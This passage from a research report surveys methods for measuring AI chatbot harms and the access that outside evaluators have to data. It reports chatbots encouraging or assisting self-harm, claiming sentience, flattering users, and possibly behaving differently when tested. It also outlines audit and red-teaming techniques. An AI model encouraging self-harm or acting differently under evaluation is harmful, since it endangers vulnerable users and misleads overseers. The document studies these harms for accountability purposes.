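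These filters make it risky to compare companies by incident count. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, links more of them to OpenAI than to any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. ChatGPT may be unusually harmful, but its hundreds of millions of users and constant press attention could also explain the count. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that the number of articles attached to an incident doesn't measure public interest either, because a single prolific contributor often submits many of them. Atherton and McGregor themselves warn researchers not to present the counts as safety rates without a sound measure of exposure. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* more safely treats the monitor's data as shares of media coverage.

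Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate a rate for the self-harm cases. They applied OpenAI's figure of 0.15% of weekly users to all the main chatbots and estimated that American conversations involving suicidal thoughts or self-harm grew from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate that 2.4 million of these got a bad reply in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. By these estimates, the number of bad replies rose by two-thirds, while the share of these conversations that got one fell from 60% to 33%.

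Both rates are probably too high, and the improvement may be exaggerated, because they are based on OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult conversations. Mengesha and colleagues estimate a 59% chance that the rate fell while use grew, and a 32% chance that the data are inconclusive. They also had to rely on the developer for both the numerator and the denominator of the rate.

### Estimating the cases nobody recorded

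A method called *capture-recapture* estimates how many cases are missing from two incomplete lists by looking at how much they overlap. Suppose psychiatrists list 60 people with chatbot-related delusions, a helpline lists 40, and 12 people appear on both. The psychiatrists found 12 of the helpline's 40 cases, or 30%. If they find 30% of all cases, their 60 imply a total of 200. In general, if the lists have *n*₁ and *n*₂ cases with *m* in common, and *N* is the true total, then *m*/*n*₂ should be close to *n*₁/*N*, so:

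*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

The two lists name 88 different people between them, which leaves about 112 that neither has found.

The formula assumes that being on one list makes a case no more or less likely to be on the other. *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* (Lum and Ball, 2015) examines what happens when that isn't true. Lum and Ball, who worked for a non-profit that applies statistics to human rights abuses, studied two official lists of killings by US police over eight years. The lists had 3,620 and 3,385 deaths, with 1,681 in common, so the formula gives a total of about 7,290. But in 26 states, officials had relied entirely on the news media to find deaths for one of the lists, and a killing that makes the news is probably easier for the other list's compilers to find too. That inflates the overlap, *m*, which is in the denominator, so the estimate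 is too low. Lum and Ball corrected for this dependence using measures of it from five countries where they had at least three lists of killings, and the US total rose to about 10,000, of which nearly half were on neither list.

AI incident databases have a more extreme version of this problem. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) draws on three of them, including the two described above, and all three collect incidents from the news. Suppose 1,000 people are harmed and newspapers cover 200 of the cases. One database records 120 of those 200 and another independently records 100, so about 60 appear in both. The formula gives 120 × 100 / 60 = 200, the number of cases in the news, so the estimate leaves out the 800 cases that no newspaper covered.

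Poor matching causes the opposite error. If researchers don't notice that two entries describe the same death, *m* is too small and the estimate is too high.

An independent body would do better to combine lists that people get onto in different ways, such as coroners' files and the records of psychiatric clinics and a helpline. The lists would still be somewhat related, because a family that asks for help in one place may be more likely to ask in another. But with three lists, researchers can estimate how strongly each pair is related.

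### Patients, surveys and donated conversations

A case series is a set of patients with a similar condition, described by clinicians who treated them or reviewed their files. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients who indicated that a chatbot may have harmed their mental health. Clinicians can judge whether a patient is delusional, which a newspaper can't, but they can't easily judge whether the patient would have become ill anyway. Delusions often take their content from the technology of the day. A well-known 1919 study described patients who believed that a machine was influencing them through invisible wires. The machine did not exist, so it can't have caused their delusions.

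Surveys reach people who never see a psychiatrist, but their results depend heavily on the question and on who answers. Moore and colleagues cite a survey in which 24% of US adults said they had used chatbots for mental health. Mengesha and colleagues cite another in which 35% of US adults under 50 said they used AI tools for mental health support every week. In a British survey, 8% of adults said they used AI weekly for "emotional purposes". The ages, countries and wording all differ, so these numbers can't be read as a trend. In another survey, 42% of American teenagers said that they or someone they knew had used an AI companion in the past year. If one student in a class of 25 had used one and the whole class knew, all 25 could truthfully say yes. Asking people directly whether a chatbot harmed them leaves the hardest judgement to the respondent.

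Donated chat logs fill one of the gaps in product tests because the messages come from real users. Moore and colleagues collected logs from 19 people through a public survey and a support group for people who say that AI harmed them emotionally. The logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. After reading samples, the researchers defined 28 behaviours, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had a language model label every message. To check the model's labels, they labelled 560 messages by hand. Agreement beyond chance, measured by kappa, was 0.57 between the model and the human majority and 0.61 among the humans.

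The chatbots claimed or implied sentience in 21% of their messages, and ascribed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5%. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56% of those cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10%. The paper gives two figures, a third and 17%, for how often the chatbot encouraged or assisted violent thoughts when users expressed them. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

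The counts of suicidal and violent messages are more reliable than the rest because two researchers read every message the software flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. They did not read every unflagged message, so both counts could be too low.

The study can't show how common such conversations are, or whether flattery causes delusions. Every donor believed that a chatbot had done harm, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. Chatbots may flatter contented users just as much. Researchers could check with a case-control study comparing these logs with those of equally heavy users who stayed well. The study also can't show why conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are already absorbed may be more likely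 to express romantic interest.

Moore and colleagues received a gift from OpenAI and free use of OpenAI's and Google's models. OpenAI's GPT-4o took part in most of the conversations. The researchers still criticised the chatbots' behaviour and called on companies to share anonymised reports of harm with outside researchers. Donated logs can also make product tests more realistic. *DelusionEval* (2026) argues that existing general-purpose collections of chats lack the long conversations and emotional dynamics found among vulnerable users.

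### Records from governments and companies

Government agencies keep records on the people their software has scored, and freedom of information laws can require them to release some. ProPublica, a US non-profit newsroom, used such records in *Machine Bias* (2016) to investigate COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. It obtained the scores of thousands of people arrested in one Florida county and checked who faced new charges over the next two years. Among people with no new charges, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have had a higher-risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups.

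Both claims can be true. Suppose 500 of 1,000 Black defendants and 400 of 1,000 white defendants go on to reoffend, and the program labels 600 of the Black defendants and 350 of the white defendants high risk. If 60% of those labelled high risk in each group reoffend, the label is equally accurate for both groups. But the program has also mislabelled 240 of the 500 Black defendants who did not reoffend (48%), compared with 140 of the 600 white defendants who did not (23%). Researchers can establish both facts from the records, but people still have to decide which kind of fairness matters more.

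ProPublica studied real defendants without needing the developer's code. But new charges depend partly on whom the police choose to arrest, and unequal error rates don't show how many people judges jailed because of a score. The link to harm is easier to trace when police arrest someone a face recognition program has picked out. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 2026 American Civil Liberties Union tally of more than a dozen wrongful arrests in which police had relied on such software.

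Freedom of information laws generally don't cover private companies, so outsiders depend on leaks, lawsuits and, in some places, a legal right to platform data. *Mountains of Evidence*, from After Babel, was written by campaigners against children's use of social media and points to a collection of 31 internal Meta studies that became public through leaks or litigation. These studies can reveal a lot about what the company knew, but they are a less reliable guide to its research as a whole, because whistleblowers and opposing lawyers are more likely to release a study that found harm than one that found nothing.

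### Comparing people over time

A cohort study measures people before the harm occurs and follows them. Researchers might record how lonely 15-year-olds are, ask which chatbots they use, and return every six months to ask about depression. They would know whether the chatbot use or the depression came first, which a single survey can't reliably show. But lonely teenagers may be more likely both to use a chatbot and to become depressed. Researchers can compare users and non-users who were equally lonely at the start, but they can't adjust for differences they didn't measure.

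Cohorts also have to be large. If a serious outcome affects 1% of non-users and 1.5% of users, a study needs about 7,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The study may take years, and the company may have replaced the product several times by then.

A natural experiment uses a change that the researchers did not make. In its early years, Facebook opened to American colleges at different times. The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared the change in students' mental health when Facebook reached a college with the change over the same period at colleges at other stages of the rollout. They found that Facebook's arrival made mental health worse. They used an existing student health survey and did not need Facebook to run an experiment.

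Researchers can also estimate harm when an AI company changes its rules for only some users. Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, announced in 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s. Suppose severe distress then fell from 10% to 8% among its 17-year-old users and from 10% to 9% among its 18-year-old users, who could continue. The extra fall of one percentage point would be the estimated effect of the ban. This estimate is reliable only if distress would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, which is less likely if many 18-year-olds left school that summer. The effect would look smaller if the younger users lied about their age or moved to a rival app. Researchers would also need survey answers from before the ban, which an independent body would already have if it surveyed teenagers every year.

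### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Random assignment removes most of these doubts. In 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI published a four-week randomised trial of chatbot use. They compared text, a neutral voice and a more engaging voice, and asked participants to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI's companion paper, says the two institutions jointly obtained ethics approval and registered their questions and hypotheses in advance. Each participant received $100, so paying 1,000 people would cost $100,000.

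*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that participants were slightly less lonely after four weeks but also socialised slightly less with real people. It also reports higher emotional dependence on chatbots and more problematic use. The change in loneliness was very small, with a coefficient of −0.02 for a measure scored from 1 to 4. More importantly, every participant used a chatbot, so the trial can show whether one kind of chatbot is worse than another but not whether people would be better off without one. The researchers acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the changes in loneliness and socialising.

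Participants were randomly assigned a version of the chatbot, but they had some choice over how long they used it. If heavy users end up lonelier, the chatbot may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. Comparing heavy and light users therefore gives no stronger evidence than a cohort study, even though the data come from a randomised trial.

Cooperation with OpenAI made it easier to assign people to different versions of the same product and to measure how much they used it. An outside team could compare existing chatbots, but it would struggle to change only the voice's personality. However, cooperation also meant that OpenAI shared control of the study. Registering hypotheses in advance makes it harder to change them after seeing the results, but it doesn't ensure that a study includes a particular question or comparison group. There is no evidence that OpenAI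 objected to a group without a chatbot. Still, a company choosing between voices would want to know which is safer, while a parent might first ask whether a child should use a chatbot at all. Meta's Project Mercury included a group that stopped using the product, but Meta didn't publish the result.

Researchers can include a control group without a developer's help. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) describes a week-long experiment in which chatbot users were significantly less lonely than the control group on four of the seven days. But the experiment measured users' loneliness right after each session, so the benefit might have been short-lived.

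Trials are least useful for the most serious harms. No ethics board would let researchers assign suicidal people to a chatbot they expect to encourage suicide. By OpenAI's estimate, a trial of 1,000 ordinary users would include only one or two such people in a given week. A trial can also miss effects that spread between people. A teenager who gives up an app while her friends stay on it may feel left out, though they might all be happier if they left together. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) argues that effects on individuals can't simply be added up to give the effect on a society.

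### Acting before the evidence is conclusive

In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, published in *Science*, Orben and Matias (2025) argue that evidence of this quality arrives too late. They begin with Molly Russell, a 14-year-old Londoner who died by suicide in 2017. A coroner's inquest blamed "depression and the negative effects of online content", yet scientists were still debating whether digital technologies cause harm. Her father had her phone, but according to Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, technology companies took years to give the coroner data about her last months.

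The two researchers describe a cycle in an account of the article from the University of Cambridge, where Orben works. Companies release products to millions of people and leave much of the safety research to outside scientists, who have little money or data. Good evidence on whether the products cause harm therefore comes late or not at all. Governments hesitate to regulate without that evidence, which gives companies even less reason to pay for research. The products can also change every week, so a study may be out of date before researchers finish it.

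Orben and Matias want public registries where people can report harm themselves, and they suggest adding the role of technology to existing records such as death registers. They also propose "minimum viable evidence", a lower threshold at which researchers and policymakers would start testing remedies while still studying the cause. Panels of affected people, members of the public or experts could set this threshold, and it would fall if a company obstructed outside research and kept its own safety testing secret. They also point to lists that rank chemicals by their potential for harm. Consumer Reports, a US non-profit that tests products, describes a digital version called a "Bad if true" list, on which suspected harms would move up or down as evidence came in.

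A public registry would catch cases that no journalist covers, but it would still produce counts instead of rates, and the number of reports would probably jump after every widely publicised death. Such reports are better used to set research priorities than to decide what to ban, which requires more certainty.

A lower threshold also means more false alarms. Suppose that 10 of 100 suspected harms are real, and that a quick study detects 80% of real harms but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag eight real harms and nine false ones. Responding to the false ones with break reminders would do little damage, but banning the products could do more. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved more with a therapy chatbot than those on a waiting list did. A ban on all such products would take that help away. The World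 Happiness Report (2026) warns that policies based on overstated evidence can be ineffective or do unintended harm.

Penalising developers for obstruction would weaken their incentive to avoid research that might reveal harm, an incentive that former Meta researchers say influenced the company's decisions. But secrecy doesn't prove that a product is dangerous, so a regulator would still need some independent sign of harm.

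Acting early is least risky when a remedy is cheap and easy to reverse. Regulators could also introduce it first in randomly chosen schools or regions and compare them with those that don't have it yet, which would help produce the missing evidence.

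## What access do outside evaluators need, and what blocks it?

Outside evaluators can learn only as much as their access allows, and the company they study usually controls that access. For example, the Center for Countering Digital Hate showed that ChatGPT would write goodbye notes for an invented 13-year-old, but the Center couldn't find out how many real teenagers had received one because only OpenAI has those records.

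### Five levels of access

| Level | What evaluators get | A question that takes at least this much access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public product | An ordinary account | What does the app tell a 13-year-old who mentions cutting? |
| Programming interface (API) | Automated queries, sometimes with the probability of each word | Does the model give a dangerous answer once in 1,000 conversations or once in 10,000? |
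| Model internals | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its intermediate calculations | Does the model detect that a user is a child, then answer as it would an adult? |
| Company documents and staff | Internal tests, complaints, design decisions and interviews | Did the company know about the failure before it released the product? |
| Data on real use | Logs, user surveys and the company's own experiments | How many children received such an answer, and did they use the app more afterwards? |

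The levels of access don't always build on one another. Researchers could study usage data without seeing the weights, and an API leaves out the app's filters and parental controls.

An API mainly adds scale. A team working by hand might hold 300 conversations, which even without a failure can rule out only rates above about 1%, while software can hold 30,000. Some APIs also return the probability of each word, which lets evaluators measure events too rare to sample. The probability of a whole reply to a given message is the product of the probabilities of its words, each calculated from the words before it:

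P(reply) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

If the result is one in a million, evaluators would need about three million ordinary attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing that reply at least once. But the formula covers only one exact wording, and a dangerous answer can be worded in thousands of ways, so the result is a minimum for the chance of getting that answer.

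Evaluators with access to a model's internals can look for the cause of a failure. Suppose a chatbot gives children the same diet advice as adults. Evaluators could feed it messages from users whose ages they know, record its intermediate calculations, and train a simple classifier to predict age from them. If the classifier works on new messages, those calculations contain information about the user's age. Evaluators can then alter that information to make the user seem younger and see whether the advice changes. If it doesn't, the model probably isn't using the information, and more training might fix that. If the classifier fails, the product may need a separate age check.

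*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) gave the first full account of what black-box testers miss. These testers have to guess which messages will make a model misbehave, and finding none may only mean that they guessed badly. With access to the model's weights, which the paper calls *white-box* access, testers can calculate which small changes to a message make a harmful reply more likely and use this to guide their search. They can also briefly retrain a copy of the model to see whether safety training removed a harmful ability or only hid it. The paper also describes *outside-the-box* access to documents, code, training data and the developer's own test results, which help evaluators decide what to test.

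They conclude that evaluators should always disclose their level of access, because "we found no failures" means little unless readers know what the evaluators could examine. AVERI's proposed AI Assurance Levels grade audits partly by level of access.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that audits need at least black-box access. Querying a system gives auditors concrete evidence about it, whereas documents may describe it inaccurately. Auditors can also test situations that haven't come up yet. But the paper goes too far when it says black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice, because a model may respond differently when tested and the app may differ from the API.

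Company documents and usage data are often more useful than model weights for studying harm to people. An evaluator with ChatGPT's model weights could find new ways to make it encourage self-harm but would not know whether it had done so with a real teenager. Usage logs could show that, but they don't record what happens after the user closes the app, so researchers would need to link them to surveys or medical records to find out.

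Access has improved in some respects since 2024. Several developers now publish the weights of capable models, so anyone with enough computing power can examine them. Some also show internal evidence to chosen evaluators. However, Anthropic redacted most of what METR, a non-profit evaluator, found most informative in a November 2026 assessment. European law now requires OpenAI to give researchers data on at least part of ChatGPT.

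### Contracts, privacy and secret questions

Many tests for harm break a product's terms of service. A researcher who registers as a 13-year-old gives a false age, and one who tries to extract self-harm advice may be doing what the rules forbid. The company's software can't easily distinguish that researcher from someone who wants the advice, so it may ban the account partway through a long conversation. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, reports that some researchers fear bans or lawsuits for testing in good faith. Some companies offer special access programmes for researchers, but the companies choose who can join.

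A company can also withdraw access it once offered voluntarily. X, then called Twitter, ended free API access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used tool for studying its platforms, the following year. Boutopoulou (2026) points out in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access* that losing such access also makes it harder to check whether new protections for teenagers work. For example, Meta's 2026 settlement with US states includes default time limits for teenagers. Meta can measure how those limits affect its users, but outsiders would need its data to verify the results.

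Access to documents or a model's internals usually comes with a confidentiality contract. Companies have good reasons to require one, since a rival could copy leaked weights and an attacker could use a description of an unfixed flaw. But a contract that lets the company decide what is confidential also lets it remove embarrassing findings. Casper and colleagues suggest protecting secrets in other ways, such as letting evaluators run their analyses through a restricted connection or at a secure site, so that the weights never leave the company.

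Users' privacy is a stronger reason to restrict access. Removing names from chat logs doesn't make them anonymous, because people describe their jobs, families and illnesses. One remedy is to let researchers send their analysis code to the company and receive only totals. Totals can still reveal something about an individual if the group is small, so *differential privacy* adds random noise to each count. In its simplest form, the noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε, where ε (epsilon) sets how much the result may reveal about any one person. At a strict setting of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14 people. Noise of that size would make no practical difference to OpenAI's estimate that 560,000 weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania, but it would be too large to give a reliable count if 12 children had been injured after a particular kind of conversation. Researchers studying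 rare harms may need to see individual cases in a secure room, preferably with the users' consent.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret from developers. A developer that learns the questions can train the model to answer them and leave similar ones unfixed. But every question sent to a closed product passes through the developer's computers, so the first run of a test can reveal it. Evaluators can negotiate a promise from the developer not to store their queries, or they can run the model on hardware the developer can't monitor, which may require the developer to trust them with the weights. An easier precaution is to hold back half the questions for a later test. If a chatbot then fails 5% of the questions already used and 20% of equally difficult held-back ones, it has probably learned the used ones.

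### Article 40

In the EU, researchers can in principle get data without a company's consent. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to give researchers data for studying "systemic risks". These include harm to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being. A company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026).

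Under Article 40(12), researchers apply directly to the company for data that is already public on its service, such as posts and comments, and researchers at non-profits can qualify. Under Article 40(4), researchers can request internal data, such as records of what the service recommended to people. National regulators vet the researchers who make these requests, so the platforms don't choose them, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre.

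Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, guidance from the Irish media regulator, says that applicants for internal data must show that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and have disclosed their funding. They must also keep the data secure and request only what is necessary for their research. The research must concern systemic risk in the EU or the measures against it, and they must publish the results free of charge. The EU's definition of a research organisation covers universities and non-profit bodies whose main goal is scientific research. An independent evaluation institute could therefore qualify, but a campaign group that does some research would find it harder.

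The regulator in the country where the service has its EU base decides on data access requests. Applicants can also apply through the regulator in their own country, which forwards the request with an initial assessment, according to the European Commission's *What is the Digital Services Act (DSA)?*. The deciding country is often Ireland, because many US technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was in charge of 15 of the 25 services then on the EU's list, according to its *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

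Nobody seems to have obtained internal data in the system's first year. Applications opened on October 28, 2025, and by May 19, 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, some of them about AI features (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). A Commission official said that no researcher had yet gained access but that the process was improving (Brandstätter, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*, 2026). Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute that advises applicants, told a conference in September that regulators still hadn't approved any applications (notes in Bruns, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*, 2026).

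A team that wanted TikTok data applied through the Dutch regulator on the day the system opened, and the Irish regulator rejected the application in February. The DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) reports that the application failed five of the seven conditions. Among other things, the team had not proved its status, its commercial independence or the security of its data handling, even though two members had taken part in a pilot on how Article 40 should work. A small non-profit without a legal department would probably find the process even harder, and it would have to apply again for each platform it wanted to compare.

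Platforms had argued that their data were sensitive and that researchers might handle them carelessly. Weller replied that the same companies regularly sell such data. The concern is still partly valid for private messages, and strict security checks are reasonable there. Applicants also have to specify which data they want without having seen them. Platforms must publish catalogues of what they hold, but Weller called the existing ones superficial. Researchers have asked in particular for the results of platforms' own experiments on users. These could be the most useful records, since a company that randomly gives one group a new feature has already done the hardest part of a study like Project Mercury.

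Enforcement has gone further for public data. The Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to such data, according to *The DSA Two Years On* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. Access to public data is of little use for studying chatbots, because people's conversations with them are mostly private.

Article 40 now applies to at least part of ChatGPT. On August 31, 2026, the Commission designated it a very large online search engine, which gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) explains that the duties clearly cover ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. It is unclear whether researchers can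 get data on the many conversations that don't search the web. OpenAI must assess risks from its service's "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function might count as one. This question is crucial for research on self-harm, since a teenager who confides in ChatGPT may never trigger a search.

Evaluators can more easily get data on AI features inside services already on the list. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit based in Berlin, has requested Google's data on how AI Overviews affects traffic to other websites. Vermeulen and Lemoine imply that it already has access, which doesn't match Weller's account. But a companion app with five million European users would fall outside Article 40, even if it treated them badly.

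### Lawsuits, visa bans and subpoenas

Some evaluators have had to defend themselves in court for work that needed no special access. In July 2023 X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which had criticised it for leaving hate and disinformation online. X accused the Center of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers (Kolodny, *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out*). It also claimed the Center had broken X's terms of service by scraping (using software to collect posts automatically).

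In March 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed X's suit against the Center, writing that the "case is about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X said it would appeal. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which defends free speech, had argued in the case that companies shouldn't be able to use contract claims to punish criticism and recover damages for lost reputation. X could have had a fair claim if the Center had knowingly published false figures, but that would be a defamation case, where the central question is whether the research is accurate.

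A court victory in one country doesn't protect an evaluator from being sued in another. X is also suing Media Matters, a US media watchdog, in Ireland over an allegedly defamatory article. A California judge ordered X to stop pursuing the Irish case, but an appeals court lifted the order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for it (Varona, 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*).

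The US government took a different approach that month and banned five Europeans from entering the country. One was Imran Ahmed, the British head of the Center, who lives in Washington as a permanent resident. The government accused the five of working to censor speech or to burden American technology companies with unfair regulation (Singh and Raymond, 2026, *US judge dismisses suit by British anti-disinformation activist against deporting him*). The accusation is more about campaigning than measurement, and the Center does both. But an evaluator who recommends a remedy could face the same accusation, because most remedies involve regulating a product or removing content.

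In July 2026 Judge James Boasberg blocked the government from enforcing its wider policy against foreigners who study disinformation and hate speech online. He found that the policy probably violated the First Amendment, and that researchers could reasonably believe it put their immigration status at risk (Raymond, *US judge blocks Trump administration's visa limits for social media researchers*, 2026). On September 8 another judge, Loretta Preska, dismissed Ahmed's own lawsuit. She said that he "very well may have valid causes of action", but that a recent appeals ruling left her without the power to hear them. She kept an order protecting him from detention in force for five business days so that he could appeal. The Center for Countering Digital Hate says it then asked her to extend the order (*We will not be silenced*, 2026).

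OpenAI's subpoenas in 2025 went mostly to advocacy groups. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company, and OpenAI used the case to demand documents from at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. They included Encode, which campaigns for AI laws, and the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding or coordinating its critics. Its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, pointed out that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk. Both groups said they had received no money from him.

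Asking who pays a critic is fair, and independent evaluators should publish the answer before anyone asks. But Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said that OpenAI also demanded the group's private messages about a California AI safety bill, which have much less to do with Musk. Encode refused to hand them over, and Calvin said that OpenAI had not replied by October 2025. Such demands can do serious harm even when no judge enforces them. Tyler Johnston, the head of the Midas Project, said that the dispute had made it hard for his group to get insurance.

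### Safe harbours and flaw reports

Longpre and colleagues proposed two commitments that AI companies could make without a new law. Under a *legal safe harbour*, a company promises not to sue researchers who test its products in good faith and in the public interest, and who follow established rules for disclosing security flaws. Under a *technical safe harbour*, it promises not to close their accounts for this testing. Software companies have for years made similar promises to people who look for security holes, on condition that they report what they find and don't exploit it.

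The value of the legal promise depends on who decides what counts as good faith. At the time of the proposal, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves. A company with sole discretion can withdraw protection when the findings embarrass it, so Longpre and colleagues wanted someone else to make the final decision.

Critics object that such promises would shield bad actors, such as someone who makes sexual images of a classmate and claims to be testing the safeguards. Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would apply only to people who obeyed the law and followed strict disclosure rules, and the person making the images would have done neither. They propose that a reviewer check compliance afterwards.

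That answers the objection to the legal promise fairly well, because a court also judges conduct after the fact. It is less convincing for accounts, because a bad actor gains time to do damage if a company has to leave a suspicious account open until a reviewer decides. Longpre and colleagues propose two ways to reduce this risk. A university or non-profit could approve researchers in advance, or the company could suspend accounts as usual and offer an independent appeal. Advance approval is better for long studies, and an appeal is better for a journalist or parent who finds a problem by accident.

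A safe harbour is only a company's promise, so it can't authorise a crime, either. In many countries, a researcher who gets an image generator to produce sexual pictures of children breaks the law whatever the purpose. A safe harbour also doesn't bind governments when they decide whom to let into the country.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a larger group, proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept reports of many kinds of flaw, and a shared centre that passes each report to every affected developer. The centre would help because a message that gets past one chatbot's safeguards often works on others, and a researcher may not know whom to contact at each company.

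Security researchers normally give a company time to fix a flaw before they publish, since publication helps attackers. The case for waiting is weaker when a chatbot gives self-harm advice to children who ask ordinary questions, because parents can act on a warning immediately and delay exposes more children. A sensible compromise would be to publish the type of failure promptly and withhold wording that would help someone cause harm deliberately.

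### The 2020 Facebook election studies

Safe harbours protect people who test a product, but they don't provide data on its users. The most ambitious voluntary arrangement for sharing that data so far is probably Meta's with 17 outside academics, who studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side. In one experiment, consenting users saw posts in chronological order for three months instead of ranked by Meta's algorithm. They spent much less time on the apps, but the researchers found no significant change in political polarisation.

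The project had unusually strong protections for the academics' independence. They took no pay from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had final say over the papers' contents. Meta could object only on legal or privacy grounds. But Meta paid for the research, and its staff handled the raw data, which the outside academics could not see. In 2024 another team, led by Chhandak Bagchi, reported in *Science* that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm around the election to reduce misinformation. Users who kept the algorithmic feed may therefore have seen less misinformation than usual, which could have made switching to a time-ordered feed look less beneficial.

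Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as its independent rapporteur. He judged the studies rigorous and ethical, and found that the academics had won arguments with Meta's staff. But outsiders didn't know enough about Meta's systems to ask for everything relevant, and Meta had no clear incentive to tell them. In a 2023 *Science* essay, Wagner called the result "independence by permission" and concluded that the project was not a model for future work between companies and academics.

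## What do crash testing, consumer testing and air pollution research show?

The academics who studied Facebook in 2020 needed Meta's permission at almost every step. Evaluators in older industries have found ways to depend less on permission from the companies they study. American insurers pay a laboratory to crash cars, and consumer organisations buy products in shops as any customer would. In air pollution research, a regulator and the companies it regulates jointly pay for studies that neither may choose or edit. These bodies have worked for decades and have made mistakes in public. An AI evaluator could copy parts of each, but they differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of who pays. Experiments on auditors' pay measure that effect better.

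### Crash tests paid for by insurers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US non-profit, rates how well cars protect people in crashes. Motor insurers fund it, and insurance executives sit on its board. Insurers pay claims when people are hurt, so they gain from safer cars and have no obvious reason to prefer one carmaker to another.

IIHS chooses its tests by looking for the kinds of crash that still kill people. Its first test, introduced in 1995, imitates a head-on collision between two identical cars that overlap by 40% of their width, each travelling at just under 40 miles per hour. Instruments inside a dummy estimate the driver's injuries, and IIHS rates the car good, acceptable, marginal or poor. By 2012 virtually every car was earning a good rating, but drivers were still dying in frontal crashes, so IIHS added a harder test with an overlap of only 25% (IIHS, *Small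 overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits*, 2023).

Carmakers improved their designs for the new test, but sometimes too narrowly. At first IIHS crashed only the driver's side. In 2016 it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one did well enough to earn a good rating on the passenger's side. Carmakers had apparently concentrated on the side they expected IIHS to crash. IIHS started rating the passenger's side in 2017.

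A rating is useful only if it predicts what happens on real roads. IIHS can check this because the US federal government records every fatal crash, including the model of each vehicle involved. Two IIHS studies compared drivers' risk of death in better-rated cars with the risk in cars rated poor.

| Test | Deaths studied | Good | Acceptable | Marginal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Side impact | Drivers hit on the left side | 70% lower | 64% lower | 49% lower |
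| 25% overlap, driver's side | Drivers in all frontal crashes | 12% lower | 11% lower | 5% lower (could be chance) |

The side-impact figures come from a 2011 study reported by Automotive Fleet, a trade magazine. The study included only cars with side airbags, so airbags alone can't explain the difference. It also used ratings based only on how well the car protected the driver, whereas the published ratings cover a rear passenger too. The figures for the 25% overlap come from *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*, which adjusted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight, among other things. These figures are probably smaller than the side-impact ones partly because the study counted deaths in every kind of frontal crash, while the test imitates only one kind.

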